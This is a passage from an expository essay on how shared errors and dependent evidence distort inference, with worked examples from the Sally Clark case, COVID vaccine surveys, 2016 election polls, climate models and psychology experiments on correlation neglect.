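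| | Same consequence tested twice | Two different consequences |
|---|---|---|
| One instrument | 79% | 67% |
| Two instruments | 94% | 93% |

Using a second instrument strengthens the case a great deal. Testing a second consequence weakens it, slightly with a different instrument and considerably with the same one. Even if the hypothesis is true, both consequences hold only 11% of the time, but an instrument biased toward yes will always report both. The probability that the instrument has this bias rises from 8% to 39% after its first yes and to 67% after its second.

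A control can rule out this bias. If the instrument gives a no for a sample known to lack both signs, it can't be biased toward yes. Testing for different signs is then valuable again, because two yeses for the same sign make the hypothesis 97% probable, while one yes for each sign makes it 99.9% probable.

Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb. But they prove that, in their model, two instruments with fully independent faults always beat one, whatever they test. Their other exceptions involve instruments whose faults are partly shared, and depend on how one measures partial sharing. Claveau introduced the measure in 2013 and found exceptions only when a source had less than an 18% chance of being reliable. Landes (2021) argues in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* that this measure is inconsistent and that Claveau's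 exceptions disappear under a more natural one. The criticism has some merit, since Claveau's formulas can produce negative probabilities. If a source has a 0.1% chance of being reliable and 90% of faulty sources lean toward yes, a small step away from full sharing gives one combination a probability of about −0.5%. The exceptions in the table don't depend on the measure, because the instruments there share either all their faults or none.

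### Which kinds of independence matter

When two results support a hypothesis, the most important question is whether they could both be wrong for the same reason. Even if they couldn't, the results can still predict one another, as the readings of two good thermometers on the same porch do. A second instrument isn't always necessary. If a device's only fault is random noise, ten readings from it are as good as one reading from each of ten such devices.

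Using different equipment or methods helps only if it makes the tests less likely to share errors. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon argue that lines of evidence can rest on different materials, assumptions or theories without being probabilistically independent. For example, two laboratories may use different machines but calibrate them against the same faulty standard.

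The apparent discovery of faster-than-light neutrinos shows how to choose the next test. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos from CERN, near Geneva, had arrived sooner than light would have. The team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos and got the same result. This made it unlikely that the shape of the pulses had caused the result, but a fault in OPERA's timing equipment would have affected both measurements. The ICARUS experiment used the same beam with a different detector and found no sign of faster-than-light travel. Claveau notes that the official explanation became a fault on OPERA's side. If ICARUS had agreed with OPERA, physicists would still have had to consider errors in the beam both experiments used.

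### What agreement among climate models shows

Climate models raise the same problem on a larger scale because, as Pilditch and colleagues mention, they share components. Several European models, for example, use the ocean model NEMO. If twenty climate models with the same ocean component but different atmosphere components all predict that a current will weaken, an error in any one atmosphere component is unlikely to explain the agreement. But the agreement is much weaker evidence that the shared ocean component is right.

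Suppose the shared ocean component has an 80% chance of being adequate for the question and, if inadequate, is equally likely to push every model toward the right answer or the wrong one. Even if the models are otherwise perfect, their combined prediction has a 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%, chance of being right. Starting from even odds, no number of models with that component can make the weakening more than 90% probable. One more model, with a separate ocean component that is just as trustworthy and fails independently, would raise that probability to about 99% if it agreed.

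Separately written code doesn't guarantee that kind of independence. Both ocean components might leave out meltwater from the same ice sheet, or their developers might have adjusted them to fit the same observations. Running one model many times from slightly different starting conditions averages out the simulated weather, but every run has the same errors in its ocean.

Observations of the real climate can also share a misleading cause. Claveau and Grenier point out that unusually warm years in the Canadian Prairies and in Eastern Europe are both signs of climate change, but that El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, can produce both. Direct measurements of the ocean current's past strength would be a better check than a twenty-first model with the same ocean component, because an error in the shared code can't affect the measurements. They would be a much weaker check on the models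 if the developers had already used them to adjust the code.

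## What happens when dependence is ignored

Climate modelers generally know which of their models share an ocean component. In other fields, people who combine evidence often don't know about a shared cause, or don't think to look for one. The effect of missing a shared cause can be calculated in real cases with good records.

### Two deaths in one family

In 1999 an English court tried Sally Clark for the murder of her baby sons, Christopher and Harry, who had each died suddenly. Sir Roy Meadow, a professor of pediatrics who testified for the prosecution, told the jury about a government-funded study of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the sudden death of a baby that remains unexplained after investigation. The study gave a rate of 1 in 8,543 births for families with none of three risk factors: a smoker in the home, no wage earner, and a mother under 27 who already had a child. The Clarks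 had none of them. Meadow multiplied the rate by itself:

1/8,543 × 1/8,543 ≈ 1/73,000,000

According to the Court of Appeal's later judgment, he told the jury that two such deaths were like backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National, a British horse race, and winning four years in a row. At those odds, the chance of four wins is about 1 in 43 million. Races in different years with different horses are close to independent, unlike the deaths of two babies with the same parents and the same home.

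The jury convicted Clark, and she received a life sentence. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002), multiplying the rates is valid only if SIDS cases arise independently within families. There are strong reasons to doubt this, because unknown genetic or environmental factors may predispose a family to SIDS. *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, an expert report on the case, also rejects assuming independence by default when nobody has better information, calling it "a very extreme and a priori unreasonable position".

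The second number in the product should be the risk to a baby whose sibling has already died of SIDS. If that risk is ten times higher, the result is also ten times higher:

1/8,543 × 10/8,543 ≈ 1/7,300,000

A rare hidden factor is enough to cause an increase of this size. Suppose 1% of families like the Clarks have a predisposition that accounts for 30% of their SIDS deaths. The risk is then 1 in 285 for a baby in one of those families and about 1 in 12,000 for a baby in any other. A first death raises the probability that a family has the predisposition from 1% to 30%, so the risk to the next baby is:

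0.3 × 1/285 + 0.7 × 1/12,000 ≈ 1/900

This is more than nine times the original rate, even though the deaths are independent within each type of family.

The tenfold figure comes from *Recurrent sudden unexpected death in infancy* (Garstang, Campbell and colleagues, 2020), a study of 6,608 babies in Care of Next Infant, a British program for families who have already lost a baby suddenly. In 26 families a second baby died, a rate of 3.93 per 1,000 births, compared with a national rate of 0.31. But the 26 deaths include accidents, illnesses and killings, while the national rate covers only unexplained deaths. Counting only unexplained deaths in the program gives 2.27 per 1,000, about seven times the national rate. *Risk of Sudden Infant Death Syndrome Among Siblings*, a Danish study of more than 2.6 million births, also found a higher rate of SIDS among siblings of babies who had died of it.

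Known risk factors explain some of this increase. Campbell, Hall and colleagues (2008), in *Recurrence rates for sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS)*, sorted families by how many of the three risk factors they had and assumed that deaths were independent within each group. In 100 million births, about 69,000 babies would die of SIDS. If the next baby in each of those families had only the average risk, about 48 of those next babies would also die. The model predicts 102, because a family that has lost one baby is more likely than average to be at high risk. Families with all three factors have fewer than 2% of the babies but would suffer 36% of the second deaths.

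The figure of 1 in 8,543 already accounts for these three factors, so any further dependence in a family like the Clarks would have to come from something the study didn't measure. Campbell and colleagues compared their model with earlier records from the British program. The model predicted 14 second deaths and there were 18, a difference that is within the expected range but may indicate unmeasured factors. They conclude that nobody can calculate how much such factors raise the risk for a particular family. The figure of ten for the Clarks is therefore only an illustration.

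### The chance of two deaths is not the chance of innocence

The jury needed to know whether two SIDS deaths or two murders were more likely, since both are extremely rare in one family. Some newspapers misread the 1 in 73 million figure as the probability that Clark was innocent, a mistake called the prosecutor's fallacy. This error is separate from assuming independence, and it would have been an error even if the figure for two SIDS deaths had been correct.

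Dawid showed this with a deliberately bad calculation. Of 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, 14 were officially recorded as murdered in their first year. Squaring that rate puts the chance of two murders in one family at about 1 in 2.2 billion. If squaring were valid for both causes, two SIDS deaths would be 29 times more likely than two murders, before considering the medical evidence. But squaring isn't valid for murder either, since a parent who has killed one child may be far more likely than average to kill another.

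Counting families directly avoids multiplying probabilities. Among the 26 families in the study by Garstang and colleagues, 12 had a first and a later death that both remained unexplained, and two had more than one homicide or probable homicide, a ratio of 6 to 1. But the numbers are small, and some of the unexplained deaths could be undetected homicides.

Clark's first appeal failed in 2000. The judges thought the exact figure didn't matter as long as repeated SIDS deaths were very unusual. In 2003 the Court of Appeal quashed her convictions, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed laboratory results suggesting that Harry might have died of an infection. The judges heard little argument about the statistics but thought these would probably have been a separate ground for allowing the appeal. They also noted that if a second death were as unlikely as Meadow's figure implied, the program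 for bereaved families would be wasted effort.

### A quarter of a million answers worth about eight

Ignoring a shared error in surveys makes an average look too precise, just as multiplying made a pair of events look too improbable in the Clark case. During the first half of 2021, several surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of these surveys with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's count of doses.

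| Survey | Answers per round | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 | 17 points | 8 people |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 | 14 points | 12 people |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 | 4 points | about 140 people |

The last column assumes that 60% of adults had received a dose. A random sample of m people then has a typical error of 0.49/√m, which equals 17 percentage points if m is about 8. Bradley and colleagues calculated an effective sample size of less than 10 for the Facebook survey in April. The usual formula for random samples would have given the survey a margin of error of only about 0.2 points.

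The cause was selection bias, which acts as a shared error. Suppose 60% of adults have received a dose, and that 13 in every 10,000 of them answer the survey, compared with only 6 in every 10,000 of the others. The survey then reports:

0.6 × 13 / (0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 6) ≈ 76%

Everyone may have answered truthfully, but the same filter affected whose answers were received, so each answer is 16 percentage points more likely to be a yes than a randomly chosen adult's. Collecting more answers in the same way doesn't reduce this error, just as weighing more people doesn't correct a scale that reads too heavy.

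Bradley and colleagues used a formula that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018. For a population of N people, of whom n answer:

error = ρ × √[(N−n)/n] × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, and ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between answering the survey and being vaccinated. With 255 million adults and 250,000 answers, the square root is about 32, so an error of 17 points requires a correlation of about 0.011. That correlation looks negligible because almost nobody answers the survey, whether vaccinated or not. In a random sample it would typically be about 0.00006.

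Adults without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and the Facebook survey underrepresented them by nearly 20 percentage points and didn't adjust for education or race. The Census survey adjusted for both and was still 14 points too high, so these factors can't have been the whole problem. Axios–Ipsos recruited people by mail and gave tablets and internet access to those without it at home. When Bradley and colleagues adjusted one round of its results using only the Facebook survey's age and gender factors, the error was still just 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at about the same time. Careful recruitment seems to have mattered more than later adjustment. However, two of three other small or medium-sized surveys also missed the CDC's figure, so a small sample didn't guarantee accuracy.

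Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Facebook survey, replied in *Big data, big problems* that they had built it to detect changes and compare places, not to estimate national totals. A steady bias cancels in such comparisons, as a scale's two-kilo error does when someone weighs themselves with and without a suitcase and subtracts. The designers calculated that matching the accuracy of the survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people on one of its worst days in March, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. An effective sample size of less than 10 therefore applies only to the national estimate.

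Their defense works less well for changes over time, because the survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. An error can grow like this even if the filter stays the same. With the response rates in the example above, the survey would report 10% when 5% of adults were vaccinated and 76% when 60% were. It would show a rise of 66 points when the real rise was 55.

The same thing happened in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares a survey of about 25,000 people per week, from the same Facebook-based project, with a survey of about 2,700. The larger survey overestimated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average and the smaller one by 14. One would expect an error of about 37 points from asking one or two people at random.

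### State polls that miss together

Before the 2016 US presidential election, forecasters used state polls to estimate Hillary Clinton's chances of beating Donald Trump. Their answers depended heavily on whether they expected polls in different states to err in the same direction. Forecasts that treated the states' errors as nearly independent put her chances at around 98% or 99%. FiveThirtyEight, whose model allowed for large shared errors, gave her about 71%.

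Suppose a candidate has an 80% chance of winning each of three states. The table shows her chances if she needs only one of them and if she needs all three, assuming that polling errors follow bell curves.

| Polling errors in the three states | Wins at least one | Wins all three |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99.2% | 51% |
| Correlation of 0.75 | 91% | 67% |
| Identical | 80% | 80% |

Suppose a candidate leads the polls in three close states and needs to win only one of them. If the polling errors are independent, she loses all three only if three separate polls happen to be wrong, but a single shared error can lose her all three. Assuming independence therefore makes a candidate with several routes to victory look safer than she is, and makes a candidate who must win every close state look less safe than she is.

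In 2016 the polls' errors turned out to be shared. *How did Donald Trump Surprisingly Win the 2016 United States Presidential Election?* (2018) points to consistent differences between the final polling averages and the results, nationally and in individual states, that the polls' margins of error can't explain. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) applies Meng's formula to survey data from 2.3 million potential voters, about 1% of those eligible. The correlation between answering and supporting Trump was about −0.005, enough to make the data no more accurate about his vote share than a random sample of 400 people. That correlation corresponds to an underestimate of about 2.5 percentage points, while the margin of error for 2.3 million random answers would be less than a tenth of a point.

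The bias was still present eight years later. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) calculates the correlation for each state in a 2024 poll. For Trump, the values center on −0.0044 among all respondents and −0.0030 after a correction for who voted. The errors mostly have the same sign, so they don't cancel when the states are combined.

### Experiments on correlation neglect

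Correlation neglect is the tendency to treat dependent sources as independent. The economists Enke and Zimmermann tested it in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019) by asking people to estimate an unknown number from several computer-generated signals. In one version, some of the signals were averages that all included the same original signal. Suppose the four original signals are 20, 10, 10 and 10, so the best estimate is their average, 12.5. A participant sees the 20 and then its average with each of the other three, which is 15 each time. These four numbers average 16.25 because each of them includes the 20. Anyone who notices this can recover each missing 10 by doubling 15 and subtracting 20.

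Enke and Zimmermann found that many participants double counted the common signal, while others corrected for it. Most participants could do the arithmetic, and drawing their attention to the original signals improved their estimates considerably, so the main difficulty seems to have been noticing that a correction was needed.

In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil compared articles that reached the same conclusion from separate sources with articles that all relied on one source. Readers found the two sets about equally convincing, although the second set contained much less evidence.

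A newer experiment separates noticing dependence from allowing for it. In *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024) gave 80 people one medical case and one criminal case. Each case began with a 10% chance that a patient had a tumor or that a suspect was guilty. Two experts, one novice and one senior, then reported that this was true. The novice was right 80% of the time and the senior expert 95%. In one of the cases, the second expert had read the first expert's report.

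Participants noticed the second report's dependence on the first. They rated it 46 out of 100 when the expert had read the first report and 11 when the expert hadn't. But the difference between their final probabilities, 84% and 87%, was not statistically significant. People who saw more dependence changed their minds a little less after the second report, but perceived dependence explained only about 4% of the variation.

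The correct answer for independent reports is:

odds = 1/9 × 4 × 19 ≈ 8.4 to 1

When the reports were independent, the correct probability was 89%, so the participants were slightly too cautious. When the reports were dependent, the probability depends on how often the novice copied the senior expert. It is 76% if the novice copied half the time and 68% if the novice always copied. The participants' answer of 84% is reasonable only if the novice mostly ignored the senior expert, which doesn't match how they rated the dependence.

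Strittmatter and colleagues cite less discouraging experiments, in which people gave more weight to informants who hadn't seen one another's opinions. They also suggest that their own study may have made the problem too complicated by using experts who differed in reliability, but they didn't include a comparison with equally reliable experts.

### When a dependent report is worth more

People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that dependence always weakens evidence. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018), in *Integrating dependent evidence*, told 200 Americans about a plane crash with a 50% chance of being sabotage. Two investigators, Bailey and Campbell, each had a 20% chance of error when working alone. In one scenario Bailey saw Campbell's report before writing her own, and in the other she didn't.

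Suppose that seeing a correct report cuts Bailey's chance of error to 10%, while seeing an incorrect one raises it to 40%. The probability of sabotage is then:

| Reports received | Bailey hadn't seen Campbell's report | Bailey had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey reports sabotage | 80% | 84% |
| Both report sabotage | 94% | 90% |
| Bailey reports sabotage, Campbell doesn't | 50% | 60% |

A single report can be stronger evidence if the person giving it has consulted the other source, as in the storm example. Dependence weakens the case only when Bailey's and Campbell's reports agree. When they disagree, knowing Campbell's conclusion makes Bailey's report stronger, because she reached her own conclusion despite it.

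Participants estimated how Campbell's report would affect Bailey, and Pilditch and colleagues used each person's estimates to calculate which scenario that person should have judged to give more support for sabotage. With three possible answers, guessing would be right a third of the time. When the investigators agreed, 46% of participants chose correctly, compared with 36% when the investigators disagreed and 34% when only Bailey had reported. Participants tended to favor independence even when their own estimates implied that dependence gave more support.

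However, many participants may have missed the advantage of dependence because it was very small in this test. The participants' median estimates of Bailey's chance of error were 15% after a correct report and 36% after an incorrect one. With those figures, dependence raises the probability of sabotage only from 80% to 81% in the first row of the table and from 50% to 52% in the last.

### Saving memory by assuming independence

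In *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning* (2024), Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues suggest that people treat their beliefs as independent because storing the connections between them would take too much memory. The full table of probabilities described earlier would have about 10⁹⁰ entries for 300 yes-or-no questions.

The model concerns someone who is unsure whether a hypothesis is true and whether a source is reliable. A reliable source is right 75% of the time, while an unreliable one is right only half the time. Suppose the person starts at 50% on both questions, and the source reports that the hypothesis is true. The probability of the hypothesis rises to 62.5%, and the two beliefs become linked, since the hypothesis is now 75% likely if the source is reliable but only 50% likely if it isn't. An ideal reasoner remembers this link, but the person in the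 model remembers only the two separate probabilities and treats them as independent when the next report arrives.

| Supporting reports from the same source | Ideal reasoner | Person who forgets the link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 72% | 74% |
| 5 | 89% | 94% |

If the source is unreliable, all five reports are worthless together, and someone who forgets the link gives too little weight to this possibility.

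The error becomes much larger when a second source disagrees. Suppose it gives five reports that the hypothesis is false. By symmetry, an ideal reasoner returns to 50%. The person who forgets the link decides that the second source is probably unreliable, because it contradicts what they now believe, and ends at 81%. Their trust in that source falls to 8%, compared with 46% for an ideal reasoner. If the sources had reported in the opposite order, the person would have ended at 19%.

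This is confirmation bias, the tendency to find and interpret evidence in ways that support existing beliefs. In the model, two people can also disagree more after receiving the same evidence. If one starts out 80% confident in a claim and the other 20%, and both hear from one source on each side, each comes to trust the source that agrees with them. In an exact Bayesian version of the model, their disagreement can grow only if they also start with different levels of trust in the sources.

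The simulations show that forgetting these links would produce confirmation bias, but not that such forgetting causes the bias people actually have. Researchers could test this by comparing people who receive evidence gradually with people who receive it all at once. If Pilgrim and colleagues are right, the second group should show less bias, because they have no links to forget between reports.

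### Strong evidence and small clues

People can also be too reluctant to trust evidence. In a blog post on strong evidence, Mark Xu argues that observations with enormous likelihood ratios are common. The odds that a stranger is named Mark Xu are perhaps 1 to a million. After he introduces himself by that name, most people would accept a bet at 20 to 1 that it is the name on his driver's license. The introduction must therefore have had a likelihood ratio of about 20 million to 1, or 24 bits of evidence.

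Xu thinks that evidence of being an exceptional stock trader might also be easy to get. If only the top 1% of traders are profitable, he writes, someone needs a ratio of 200 to 1 to be 50% sure of belonging to that group. (A ratio of 99 to 1 is actually enough.)

Marcello Herreshoff replied that strong evidence more often makes an unlikely hypothesis worth considering than it makes a likely one nearly certain. If one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfectly forged license, even repeatedly inspecting a license can't make anyone more than 99.9% sure of the holder's name. A forgery would pass every inspection, so the inspections share the same error.

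Satvik Beri, who works in data science, agreed that people often underrate strong evidence, but thought they become overconfident when they add up many small clues and ignore the correlations between them. His example was a commenter's claim that a year of excellent returns is strong evidence of being a top trader. Beri objected that markets stay in one pattern for long periods, so a strategy that does well for a year will probably be average the next. He added that investors can learn almost nothing about a hedge fund's next year from its previous five. A reply to Beri pointed out that the post hadn't specified how large the returns should be or how long they should last.

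The objection doesn't affect the example of the name, which rests on one strong observation, but it matters a great deal for the trader. Suppose top traders have a good week 60% of the time and everyone else 50%. Someone who has 40 good weeks in a year and 12 bad ones has a likelihood ratio of:

1.2⁴⁰ × 0.8¹² ≈ 101

If the weeks are independent, this raises the probability of being in the top 1% from 1% to just over 50%. But suppose that in one year out of five, market conditions happen to suit an ordinary trader's strategy, which then does as well as a top trader's for the whole year. The ratio falls to:

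1 / (0.2 + 0.8/101) ≈ 4.8

The probability of being a top trader is then less than 5%. Bringing it back to about 50% would take three such years, with independent market conditions in each.
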